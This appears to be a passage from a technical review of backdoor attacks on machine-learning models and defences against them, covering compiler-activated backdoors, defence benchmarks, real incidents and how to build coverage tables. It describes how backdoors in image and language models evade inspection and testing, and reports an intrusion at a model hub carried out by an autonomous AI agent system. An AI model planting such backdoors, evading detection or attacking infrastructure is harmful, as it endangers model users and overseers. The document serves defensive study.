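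Running every query twice gives up the speed that optimisation was meant to provide. Checking a random sample uses less computation. If a service checks 1% of its queries, it has a 63% chance of checking at least one triggered query after the attacker has sent 100 of them, and a 95% chance after 300. Sampling could therefore reveal a repeated attack but would probably miss one that needs only a single query.

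False alarms are manageable for image classifiers. At the highest disagreement rate Chen and colleagues measured, 9 in 10,000, a service that checked a million harmless queries would get 900 alarms. Language models are harder to check, because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Comparing both versions' next-word probabilities on the same text is probably better than comparing their full answers.

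The check also depends on the reference. If the service runs the reference on the same chip as the optimised program, the check may miss a hardware backdoor. It will also miss a working backdoor already in the original model, as with BadNets, because both versions will give the same wrong answer.

### Verifying the compiler and its output

A defender can try to verify that the compiled program faithfully translates the model, instead of watching for wrong answers. The most ambitious way is to prove that the compiler is correct for every program it translates. Researchers have done this for a C compiler, but they used a program to check the proofs, so users have to trust that program too.

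A correct compiler optimisation can still make a program less secure. For example, it can delete an instruction that wipes a password from memory because the program never reads that memory again.

Translation validation checks, after each compilation, that the output computes the same function as the input, without proving anything about the compiler in general. It is suited to detecting a malicious compiler like ImpNet, because the added branch makes the two functions different. According to Chen and colleagues, the existing method for MLIR, a widely used framework for building machine learning compilers, covers only a limited set of well-known transformations and checks for logical errors.

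Reordering a sum is not a logical error in a compiler, but it can change how the result is rounded. If the validator requires identical results, it will reject nearly every normal compilation. If it accepts small differences, it may also accept the ones that a crafted model amplifies. Chen and colleagues leave verification of rounding differences to future work. The safe gap of 2δ needs a value of δ that holds for every input. The difference of a millionth measured on ordinary pictures does not establish such a value, because the crafted models were designed to produce a much larger difference on triggered pictures.

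Reproducible builds test whether a compiled file came from the stated source. Several parties compile the same model with the same settings and check that their files match bit for bit. If one party's computer adds a backdoor, that party's file will differ. But if everyone downloads the same infected compiler, the files will match even though they all contain the backdoor. At least one party therefore needs a compiler from an independent source.

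Comparing independent builds is harder with deep learning compilers than with ordinary software. Many of these compilers try several versions of an operation on the hardware and keep the fastest, so two untampered builds can differ because of small variations in timing. The parties making the builds would have to record those choices and reuse them. Some compilers run only when the model starts on the user's machine, so there may be no finished file to compare.

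Model signing is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for it in 2025. But a signature on the model file doesn't cover the compiled program, so the publisher or the user would have to sign that as well, and record which compiler and settings produced it.

Clifford and colleagues recommend that users of safety-critical models reject models that somebody else has compiled, along with proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They also ask compiler teams to review contributions closely, even if this means supporting fewer kinds of hardware.

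This is good advice against a malicious compiler, but it would not stop the honest-compiler attack. If the attacker publishes the crafted model, its signature is valid, the compiler is the official one, and independent builds match. The records would correctly show no tampering after publication. A defender could still use them to identify the exact compiler version, settings and hardware to use when testing the model.

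## Surveys, benchmarks and real incidents

Most experiments in the previous sections tested a few defences on attacks that the same researchers had built or chosen. These experiments show that a defence can work or fail, but not how typical the result is. Surveys help by counting what researchers have studied, and benchmarks help by running many defences under the same conditions. Real incidents show that attacks can happen outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

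### What researchers have tested

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added two more papers, including the one on STRIP, because later researchers often used these defences for comparison. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, 33% act during it and under 5% act before it.

These percentages show how much attention each type of defence gets, not how well it works. They also understate how common data sanitisation is, because Abad and colleagues class Spectral Signatures as an in-training defence even though it removes examples from the training set. Buyers of finished models can use only late defences, but Abad and colleagues think researchers neglect the earlier stages, where a defender could stop a backdoor from forming.

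The tests are narrow. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both sets of tiny pictures in ten classes, while only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common test attacks are BadNets and Blended (which lays a faint picture over the whole image), both from 2017, and the newest of the top five is from 2021.

Many papers also leave out figures that a buyer would need. About 65% of papers at AI conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the shares are about 80% and 39%. A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the model's accuracy, so the attack success rate means little without clean accuracy. About 5% of the papers report running time.

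The survey's introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but in its paper-by-paper count, about 58% of the defences consider one (roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is better evidence, though it doesn't show how hard those attackers tried.

Abad and colleagues define backdoors as training-time attacks, so their figures say nothing about how much work exists on compilers.

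### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used four network designs, five attacks and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and also tested the defences on clean models. They ran over 3,000 experiments, and the successful ones alone took more than 170 days of computing. Every defence ran with the default settings in its published code.

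The table shows a selection of the results with 1% of the training data poisoned, averaged over attacks and network designs:

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | During training | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
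| PDB | During training | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| NAD | After training | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | After training | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

NAD and PDB were the best all-round defences on the smaller datasets. On MNIST they kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and held the attack success rate to between 10% and 18%. On ImageNet-1K, PDB produced no usable result, and NAD cut the models' accuracy on clean pictures from between 64% and 82% to 0.1%, which is what a model gets by giving every picture the same label out of 1,000. NAD's attack success rate averaged 50%, probably because the rate is 100% when that label is the attacker's target and zero otherwise.

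Both columns are needed to judge a defence. Models repaired with I-BAU had an attack success rate of only 0.9%, but they misclassified 98% of ordinary pictures.

The failures on ImageNet-1K have at least two causes. First, the designers had mostly found the defences' settings by trial and error, often on small datasets, and did not explain how to choose them for a new one. Second, some defences need a lot of computation because they repeatedly group the activations of training examples or run a long gradient search, and the work grows quickly with the size of the dataset. Several runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

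Abad and colleagues didn't retune the defences, so their experiments can't show whether a method did poorly because it is unsuited to large datasets or because it had the wrong settings. They acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences. Their results fairly represent what a user gets by downloading and running the code, but not what each method's designers could achieve.

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of a poisoned training set, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. Clean accuracy stayed at about 71%, and the attack success rate never rose above 1.4%, even with a fifth of the data poisoned. But on CIFAR-100 it left models only 12% accurate, and the attack still succeeded 68.3% of the time when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

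Abad and colleagues don't explain this reversal. The number of training pictures may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class and ImageNet-1K has about 1,300, so a subset of CIFAR-100 could easily be too small to learn from. Two of the five attacks barely worked on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so Metasift's success there is against only BadNets, Blended and WaNet (which slightly warps the picture). These results don't show that Metasift is a general solution.

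For each experiment, the benchmark scores how steady a defence is across datasets by averaging how far the attack success rate on each dataset is from the mean. If a defence leaves rates of 10%, 30% and 80%, the mean is 40%, the distances are 30, 10 and 40 points, and the score is 26.7. Lower scores are meant to be better, but three of the lowest belonged to Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, two of which did severe damage on ImageNet-1K while the third didn't work there at all. The score doesn't take clean accuracy into account, so a defence that breaks every model in the same way would be rated perfectly steady.

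Some defences also harm models that have no backdoor. Without an attack or a defence, the CIFAR-100 models were about 80% accurate on average. Applying Metasift to clean data reduced their accuracy to 12.6%, and another defence, AIBD, reduced it to 3.6%. Most real models are presumably clean, so most users of such a defence would notice this damage.

Results also vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence, and the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. Many papers report only a single run, whose result could fall anywhere in that range.

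A smaller test ran Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on ten poisoned models. The detectors generally found the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks when those attacks had worked, but they missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. This agrees with the laboratory results, in which trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is a small fixed pattern.

### Contests with hidden answers

Researchers who test their own detector know which models have backdoors, so they can easily tune the detector to the test without meaning to. The TrojAI programme avoided this by testing detectors on models that the teams developing them had never seen. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for the programme, and NIST ran the evaluations. In each round, NIST released labelled models, roughly half with backdoors, and teams then submitted detectors to run on the unseen models. The rounds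 began with image classifiers and later moved on to other systems, including language models.

The two dominant approaches were reconstructing triggers and analysing weights. Many of the weight-based detectors were trained on the labelled models to recognise typical features of a backdoored network. This is legitimate in a competition, but it requires hundreds of examples made in much the same way as the suspect model, which a company that has downloaded one model from a stranger does not have.

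The even split between clean and backdoored models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a contest with 100 of each, it flags 95 models, and 90 of those are backdoored. In a public catalogue of 100,000 models with 100 backdoored ones, a detector with the same rates flags 5,085 models, of which 4,995 are clean. Someone would have to check about 56 flagged models, on average, to find one backdoor.

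Benchmarks for generative language models came later. BackdoorLLM, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, compares eight attacks on six model designs in more than 200 experiments. The attacks use poisoned data, edited weights, altered internal activations and manipulated reasoning. None of them enters through a compiler, so a defence could rank first without being tested on a compiled program.

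### Running several defences together

If no defence covers everything, the obvious answer is to use several. *Landseer* (Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in practice. It covered backdoor defences as well as tools for resisting adversarial inputs, protecting privacy, proving ownership of a model, and explaining or correcting its decisions.

Of 35 published techniques, 11 had no public code, four were for tabular data instead of images, and six had bugs that Sharma and colleagues couldn't fix. They connected 11 of the remaining 14 in a common framework, then ran over 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with one small network.

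They counted two tools as conflicting if combining them made any of the measured scores worse by more than 2%. Of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier research, eight conflicted. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial inputs, conflicted with a tool that removes backdoors after training. Duddu and colleagues' method for predicting conflicts without experiments had wrongly classed this pair as compatible.

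Watermarking also conflicted with backdoor removal. A watermark lets owners prove that a model is theirs, and one way to make it is to train the model to give particular answers to secret inputs. This is technically a benign backdoor, and a removal tool cannot distinguish it from one planted by an attacker.

Cleaning the training data before adversarial training improved both harmful-example detection and resistance to adversarial inputs by more than 5%. In two of the pipelines, swapping the data-cleaning and watermarking steps within a single stage changed watermark detection accuracy by more than 5%.

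The smaller conflicts may only be normal variation between runs. Sharma and colleagues counted a 2% difference as a conflict, but accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when they reproduced published results. All the results also come from one dataset and one network, and Abad and colleagues showed that such results can transfer badly. The framework has no compilation step. Still, the experiments show that two defences together do not always cover everything that each covers alone.

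### Compiler differences in 100 popular models

Chen and colleagues, who built the honest-compiler backdoor, also tested models that nobody was known to have tampered with. In January 2025 they took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and compiled them, unmodified, for a graphics card. In 31 of them, they found patterns that reliably made the compiled model give a different label from the original.

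To get this figure, Chen and colleagues started with ordinary photographs and used the model's gradients to change each one until the scores for the top two answers were nearly equal. They then checked whether compilation reversed the order of those scores. The figure doesn't mean that 31% of popular models contain planted backdoors, or that 31% of ordinary pictures get a different label.

Ordinary photographs seldom come so close to a tie, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on randomly chosen pictures the labels never changed.

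After finding a picture whose label changed, the researchers replaced its less important pixels with random values for as long as the rest still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural trigger. In one example, they could replace 25,373 pixels. If the picture had the usual size of 224 by 224, about half of it still had to stay fixed, which is a much larger share of the image than a small sticker on a road sign would cover.

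An attacker gets less from a natural trigger than from a planted one, because a natural trigger switches the output between two labels to which the model already gave almost equal probability, and the attacker may want neither. However, the search for natural triggers needed no access to the training process. Chen and colleagues also still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers, from 1,000 inputs each, after fine-tuning three smaller classifiers. They give no counts from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether it helped.

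The search showed that near-ties exist in many widely used models and that official compilers can change their outcome. The other 69 models may still be unsafe, because the search began from only 100 photographs and used one compiler and one kind of hardware.

### A compiler fault that reached users

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how a compiler bug degraded the answers of its commercial Claude models without any attack. On August 25, engineers deployed a change to the way Claude picks each token. The change triggered the bug, which had been hidden in XLA, the compiler that prepares programs for Google's TPU chips.

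At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one at random from a short list of the most likely. Claude's software made this list with a fast approximate method, and a bug sometimes caused it to return the wrong tokens. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025), and Anthropic believed it could also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

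Anthropic tested its models before and after changes, using benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bug was also erratic, occurring only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could appear or disappear depending on which other operations ran nearby or whether debugging tools were on.

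Two unrelated faults made the diagnosis harder. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The other inserted stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, said the resulting reports "didn't point to any single cause".

This was an accident, so it is not evidence of how often attackers use compilers. But it does show that an experienced company's checks can miss a fault that needs no trigger and affects paying customers. The same checks would be even less likely to catch a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

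The incident also exposes a gap in one of the more promising defences against compiler attacks, comparing the compiled model's next-token probabilities with those of a trusted reference. The fault occurred after the model had calculated these probabilities, so the comparison could have found no difference while users received the wrong words. The check also has to cover the code that chooses the token. In response to the fault, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed.

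### Attacks on the surrounding software

Incidents involving real attackers need careful labelling, because a break-in at an AI company is easily cited as proof that attackers are planting backdoors in models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* sensibly sorts claims into four levels: A for controlled laboratory demonstrations, B for observations of real systems without established malice, C for confirmed incidents, and D for untested hypotheses. Evidence for each link in a chain of events doesn't count as evidence that the whole chain has occurred.

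On this scale, the compiler backdoors are level A and the natural triggers in popular models are level B. Satoshi Matsuoka, who devised the scale, reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 on attacks in which someone hides a dormant instruction in widely used AI agents and later activates it to cause mass destruction. He found no public case of the complete attack, but he did find confirmed incidents involving parts of it.

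In one incident, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software and ran code on one of the company's machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The intruder then obtained credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole campaign in many thousands of separate actions. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its own models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

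The dataset did its damage by running code when the company's software opened it. Nobody had to train a model on it, so the attack was not data poisoning. A sanitiser such as Spectral Signatures would have acted too late, because it checks examples after the software has loaded them. Isolating the software that opens untrusted files would have addressed the weakness. Hugging Face closed the two code paths and tightened the controls on its clusters.

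Its staff discovered the intrusion through security monitoring that used a language model to help separate important signals from routine noise. To reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked real attack commands. They then completed the reconstruction in hours with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

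Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. The second statement is stronger, but neither suggests a backdoor in any model, so a coverage table can't count the incident as one. Still, someone with that much access to a model hub might be able to replace model files, and users who had kept fingerprints of the approved versions would be much more likely to notice.

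An earlier incident was closer to a compiler attack. In December 2022, PyTorch warned people who had installed its nightly builds (daily test versions) on Linux between December 25 and 30. The builds relied on the torchtriton package, which contains Triton, a compiler that PyTorch uses to generate code for graphics cards. Someone had uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index for Python software, and the installer gave that index priority over PyTorch's own.

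The malicious package collected information about the user's machine and sent it out along with private files, including login keys. It ran only if a program explicitly loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable releases were unaffected.

For about five days, an outsider's code was in the position a malicious compiler would occupy. The attacker used it for ordinary theft, and PyTorch reported no tampering with models. The case proves that someone can get a counterfeit compiler package onto developers' machines, which is the hardest step to demonstrate in a laboratory. It doesn't show that anyone has used such a compiler to add a backdoor like ImpNet to models.

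Data sanitisation and weight inspection would have found nothing, because the attack touched neither the data nor the weights. Black-box tests would probably have found nothing either, since stealing files needn't change a model's answers. The package's origin exposed it. It had the right name but hadn't come from PyTorch, and comparing it with the official file's fingerprint would have revealed the difference before anyone ran it. PyTorch renamed its own package and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on the public index, so that nobody else could claim that name.

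## How to build and read a coverage table

A coverage table pairs each attack with each defence and gives a verdict in each cell. A tick or a cross is usually too little, because a cross could mean that a theorem rules out the defence, that one detector failed in one experiment, or that nobody has tried. Clifford and colleagues' table has six possible entries for this reason, but those entries describe what a defender could see, not how often real detectors have succeeded. Recording both takes more work, and the first step is to decide what counts as one attack.

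### Rows and columns

"Data poisoning" is too broad for a single row. Spectral Signatures removed most of the marked photographs in Tran and colleagues' tests but did nothing against Phantom Transfer, although both attacks poison training data. The same problem occurs in tests of conventional security software. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) compares several rounds of public product tests. The same attack technique was much more visible to the products in some rounds than in others, because attackers can carry out one technique in quite different ways, and each way may need its own kind of detection.

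Each row should state where the attack enters, what it changes, what triggers it and what the attacker knows. Two attacks that differ in any of these need separate rows if the difference could change a verdict.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, use a similar rule to divide the life of a language model into 32 stages, starting a new one wherever there is an important change in who could attack, what they could reach, or how. For example, they separate training on example answers from training on people's preferences between answers, because the people who write the examples could poison the first and the people who rank the answers could poison the second. They also give optimisation, which includes quantisation, its own stage. They call this rule a heuristic, so two careful people might still draw different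 rows. A published table should therefore include its row definitions.

Each column needs to state what the defender examines and with what level of access. Black-box detection needs two columns, one for queries to the original model and one for queries to the compiled program, because the two can give opposite results, as they did with Chen and colleagues' crafted models. Weight inspection also depends on which copy of the model the defender reads. In the tables here, it means inspecting the stored model file, including its computation graph.

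With these rules, seven broad kinds of attack become ten rows:

| Attack | Enters at | Changes | Activated by | Attacker knows or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked poison | Training data | Data, then weights | A fixed pattern | Nothing about the defence |
| Disguised poison | Training data | Data, then weights | Questions on a chosen subject | The model used for screening |
| Retuned weights | Trained model | Weights | A fixed pattern | The model, but not its training data |
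| Weights shaped during training | Training process | Weights | A pattern in the input | The whole training process |
| Cryptographic backdoor | Random numbers used in training | Weights | A small change that requires a secret key | The training algorithm and its randomness |
| Altered architecture | Model design | Computation graph | A pattern in the input | The design |
| Malicious compiler | Compiler | Compiled program | An exact pattern | The compiler |
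| Compiler-activated model | Trained model | Weights | A pattern, but only after compilation | The model and the likely compiler |
| Run-time tampering | Memory | Weights of the running model | A pattern in the input | The model and the detector |
| Adversarial input | Live input | The input | Nothing further | The model and the detector |

Poisoned data and edited weights take up five rows in total because the verdicts depend on the attacker's knowledge and methods. The other rows could be split further, for example by separating backdoors activated by quantisation from those activated by a compiler, or tampering with a chat template from flipping bits in memory.

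### Choosing a verdict

A defender can settle each cell by asking these questions in order:

1. Can the attack change what the defender examines? If not, the verdict is "not present".
2. Has anyone proved that every efficient test fails? Then the verdict is "proved undetectable", with the theorem's conditions attached.
3. Has anyone run this kind of defence on this attack? Then the verdict is "detected" or "missed".
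4. If nobody has, is there evidence of something to find, such as a backdoor that works in the program the defender can query? Then the verdict is "visible but untested".
5. If there is no such evidence either, the verdict is "no study found", with the date of the search and the places searched.

A cell marked "visible but untested" identifies an experiment worth running.

Anyone building a coverage table should choose the cut-off between "detected" and "missed" before filling in the results. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) is a good example. In that study, a language model reviews a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The researchers decided in advance that the reviewer would succeed only if it flagged at least 75% of the backdoored updates and at most 9 of 320 clean ones.

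Nine out of 320 is 2.8%, but a worse reviewer might do that well by luck. The researchers chose nine because, with 95% confidence, the true false positive rate would then be below 5%. Many tests use far fewer clean models. If a detector flags none of n clean models, the same kind of upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector flags none of the clean models in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is 0.9% for 320 models but 39% for six. A detector with no false positives on six clean models could therefore still wrongly reject a third of a company's clean models.

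### What to record with each verdict

A verdict should come with the kind of evidence, its date, the type of model, the detection rate, the false positive rate and whether the attacker adapted to the defence.

A false positive rate also depends on which clean models it was measured on. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that scores the changes fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights. The threshold was set at the highest score among a group of clean models, all trained with one recipe, and the detector flagged every backdoor in the paper. The researchers then tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and two of them were false positives, scoring 5% and 6% above the threshold.

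Adjusting for the overall size of each weight change reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. However, the threshold for one of the model families was based on a single clean model. A cell that gave only "100% detection, no false positives" would not show how much the result depends on the training recipe.

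The date matters because a defence can change while its name stays the same. The reviewer in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* is a commercial model that its provider can replace, so the researchers recorded the model name returned with each reply. Conventional detection rules also change over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how exclusions added to silence false alarms build up in collections of these rules and stay there, reducing coverage.

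A coverage table needs a way to record when a paper doesn't give the necessary details. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) offers a workable method. It checked 30 security papers for ten common mistakes, with separate categories for "unclear from text" and "does not apply". Two people assessed each paper independently, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Before those discussions, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes, so a coverage table that copied papers' conclusions would carry over those mistakes.

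### Ten attacks and four checks

The following table applies the procedure to the evidence in the earlier sections. "Detected" means the defence flagged at least 75% of the attacked items and at most 10% of the clean ones. "Untested" and "no study found" cover only the evidence in those sections, so a wider search might fill some of those cells.

| Attack | Data sanitisation | Weight inspection | Queries before compilation | Queries to the running program |
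|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked poison | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed after quantisation |
| Disguised poison | Missed | No study found | Visible but untested | No study found |
| Retuned weights | Not present | Detected | Visible but untested | No study found |
| Weights shaped during training | Not present | Missed | Visible but untested | No study found |
| Cryptographic backdoor | Not present | Proved undetectable | Proved undetectable | Proved undetectable |
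| Altered architecture | Not present | Missed | Missed | No study found |
| Malicious compiler | Not present | Not present | Not present | Visible but untested |
| Compiler-activated model | Not present | Missed | Missed | Visible but untested |
| Run-time tampering | Not present | Not present | Not present | Missed |
| Adversarial input | Not present | Not present | Not present | Missed |

The "not present" verdicts come from the pipeline argument, and the "proved undetectable" ones from Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 theorem on networks with one hidden layer. The rest of the evidence is experimental. A dash marks a detail missing from this record:

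| Attack and check | Source and type of model | Flagged | False positives | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked poison, data | Tran and colleagues, 2018; image classifier | 193 of 250 examples | About 7% of examples | No |
| Marked poison, weights | Neural Cleanse, 2019; image classifiers | 4 of 4 models | 0 of 6 models | No |
| Marked poison, queries before compilation | STRIP, 2019; image classifier | All 2,000 inputs | 1% of inputs | No |
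| Marked poison, running program | Pandey and Ye, 2025; quantised image classifiers | 0 of 10 tests | – | No |
| Disguised poison, data | Draganov and colleagues, 2026; language models | At most 1.2% of examples | 7.8% of examples | Yes |
| Retuned weights, weights | Neural Cleanse, 2019; image classifiers | 2 of 2 models | 0 of 6 models | No |
| Weights shaped during training, weights | Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023; image classifiers | Detectability at most 0.66 (0.5 is guessing) | – | – |
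| Altered architecture, weights | User study by Langford and colleagues | 37% of reviewers noticed | – | – |
| Altered architecture, queries before compilation | STRIP, in a 2024 test; image classifier | 0 of 20 inputs | 0 of 20 inputs | – |
| Compiler-activated model, weights and queries before compilation | Chen and colleagues, 2025; image classifiers | Scores like those of clean models | – | – |
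| Run-time tampering, running program | Costales and colleagues, 2020; digit classifier | Scores like those of clean inputs | – | Yes |
| Adversarial input, running program | Carlini and Wagner, 2017; image classifiers | All ten detectors bypassed | – | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are close calls. Along with the poisoned photographs, Spectral Signatures discarded 3,557 of the 50,000 clean ones, or 7%. With a limit of 5% instead of 10%, the top left cell would change to "missed". Yet the cleaning almost eliminated the backdoor, which most owners of the model would consider a success. A defender who cares more about stopping the harm than finding its source should make a second table showing whether each defence blocks the attack. Voting certificates, limits on output length and human approval of dangerous commands would appear only in the second table.

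Pandey and Ye's result fits its column least well. Their five defences included Neural Cleanse, which needs gradients as well as queries, and most of the five had failed before quantisation. For run-time tampering and adversarial inputs, the important feature of the last column is that the defender examines the running system. Those experiments were not designed to study compilation.

The verdict in the last column follows from the theorem on cryptographic backdoors, although compilers don't appear in the theorem. Compiling a model with an honest compiler takes a reasonable amount of time and needs no secret key. If someone could expose the backdoor by compiling the model and querying the result, they would have an efficient test that starts from the stored weights, which the theorem rules out.

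### What an alarm is worth

As with the detectors in the TrojAI contests, the value of an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged models, about 9%, have a backdoor.

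Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still had no clear idea how low a false positive rate needs to be. According to Erbacher, most machine learning detectors wrongly flagged around one harmless event in 100, and the rare exceptions flagged one in 1,000. In the example above, the rate would have to fall to just below one in 1,000 for even half of the alarms to be real.

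The ROC curve, a common way to summarise a detector, also hides the problem. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and neither depends on how rare attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* gives the example of a detector that has an excellent curve and catches 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless cases, this detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. The paper recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, alongside the true positive rate.

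A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a first filter. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, running it on the 1,094 flagged models leaves about 90 backdoored models and 10 clean ones. About 90% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the second detector misses five more backdoored models. This works much less well if both detectors wrongly flag the same clean models, for example because those models had an unusual learning rate.

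A clean result needs the same care. The detector passes 98,906 of the 100,000 models, including five with backdoors, so the chance that a model which passes has a backdoor is about one in 20,000, down from one in 1,000. If attackers adapt and the true positive rate falls to 5%, the detector passes 95 backdoored models and the chance is still about one in 1,000, so a pass gives the buyer almost no evidence that a model is clean.

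Nobody knows how many attacks a detector has missed in unexamined models or files, but researchers can estimate the number by checking a sample of what the detector passed. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) does this for a scanner that looks for security problems in servers that connect AI agents to tools. A person inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem (1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 5.9%). Among 10,000 files that passed, about 170 might have problems, or anywhere from 50 to 590. The method is harder to apply to model backdoors, because a person who inspects a model cannot reliably recognise a hidden one.

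### Adding defences together

When a row has several good verdicts instead of one, the extra protection depends on whether the defences miss the same attacks. Suppose three defences each miss half of all attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they all miss the same half, it is 50%, and the second and third defences add nothing. The three might also catch every attack between them.

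Defences that examine the same object often miss the same attacks, so the independent figure can be misleading, although it needs no extra data. Data sanitisation, weight inspection and queries before compilation all miss a malicious compiler because the backdoor doesn't exist yet. A company has to look in the last column for a defence against this attack, however many of the earlier checks it runs. The Landseer experiments also showed that defences can interfere with each other.

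Conventional security products show how much gaps in coverage can overlap. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the detection rules in three commercial products that monitor company computers. The products had rules for 55%, 52% and 48% of the 191 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. If the gaps were independent, about 21 techniques (11%) would have no rule in any product, but 53 (27.7%) had none.

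The vendors tended to choose the same techniques. Virkud and colleagues also judged that 13 of the 53 uncovered techniques target infrastructure other than the monitored computers, and that eight involve outside platforms such as social media. The pipeline rule applies in this field too, because a product that monitors a company's computers can't detect these techniques, and buying another product of the same kind won't help.

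To estimate joint coverage properly, a tester has to run all the defences on the same attacks and measure what share of the attacks gets past every defence. Detection rates from separate papers can only give a range for that share, which is zero to 50% in the example with three defences.

### Counting cells

Reducing a whole table to a single percentage can also mislead. The table above has 40 cells. Researchers have tested a defence in 13 of them, which someone could present as 33% coverage. Only four of the 13 are marked "detected", or 10% of the table. In all four, the attacker made no attempt to evade the defence, so coverage against adaptive attackers is zero. Adding or splitting rows would change the first two percentages without changing how well anyone is protected.

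ATT&CK percentages have the same weakness, and people rely on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Virkud and colleagues, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Staff at a risk assessment company told the researchers that some customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules that the vendors rated as high risk, the percentages fell by about half, from 52% to 25% for one product and from 48% to 26% for another. Vendors give low ratings to rules that often raise false alarms or point to less serious activity. Analysts are less likely to act on these rules, but a rule they ignore still fills a cell in the table.

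The labels are inconsistent too. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two of the products had rules for. For 19 of these threats, no two products had a technique label in common, and the labels matched perfectly for only one. Two vendors had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a tool that looks up internet addresses. One labelled it as a way of controlling a hacked computer and the other as a way of stealing data, and both labels are reasonable. *The Exclusion Ratchet* sensibly concludes that ATT&CK labels are self-reported and that readers should treat them that way.

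Full coverage may not be a good target. Of the 53 techniques without a rule, 21 had no effective detection method, often because the suggested method would raise too many false alarms. A vendor could fill those cells by adding bad rules. MITRE advises against treating the catalogue as a checklist, and Virkud and colleagues blame the industry's use of the catalogue more than the catalogue itself.

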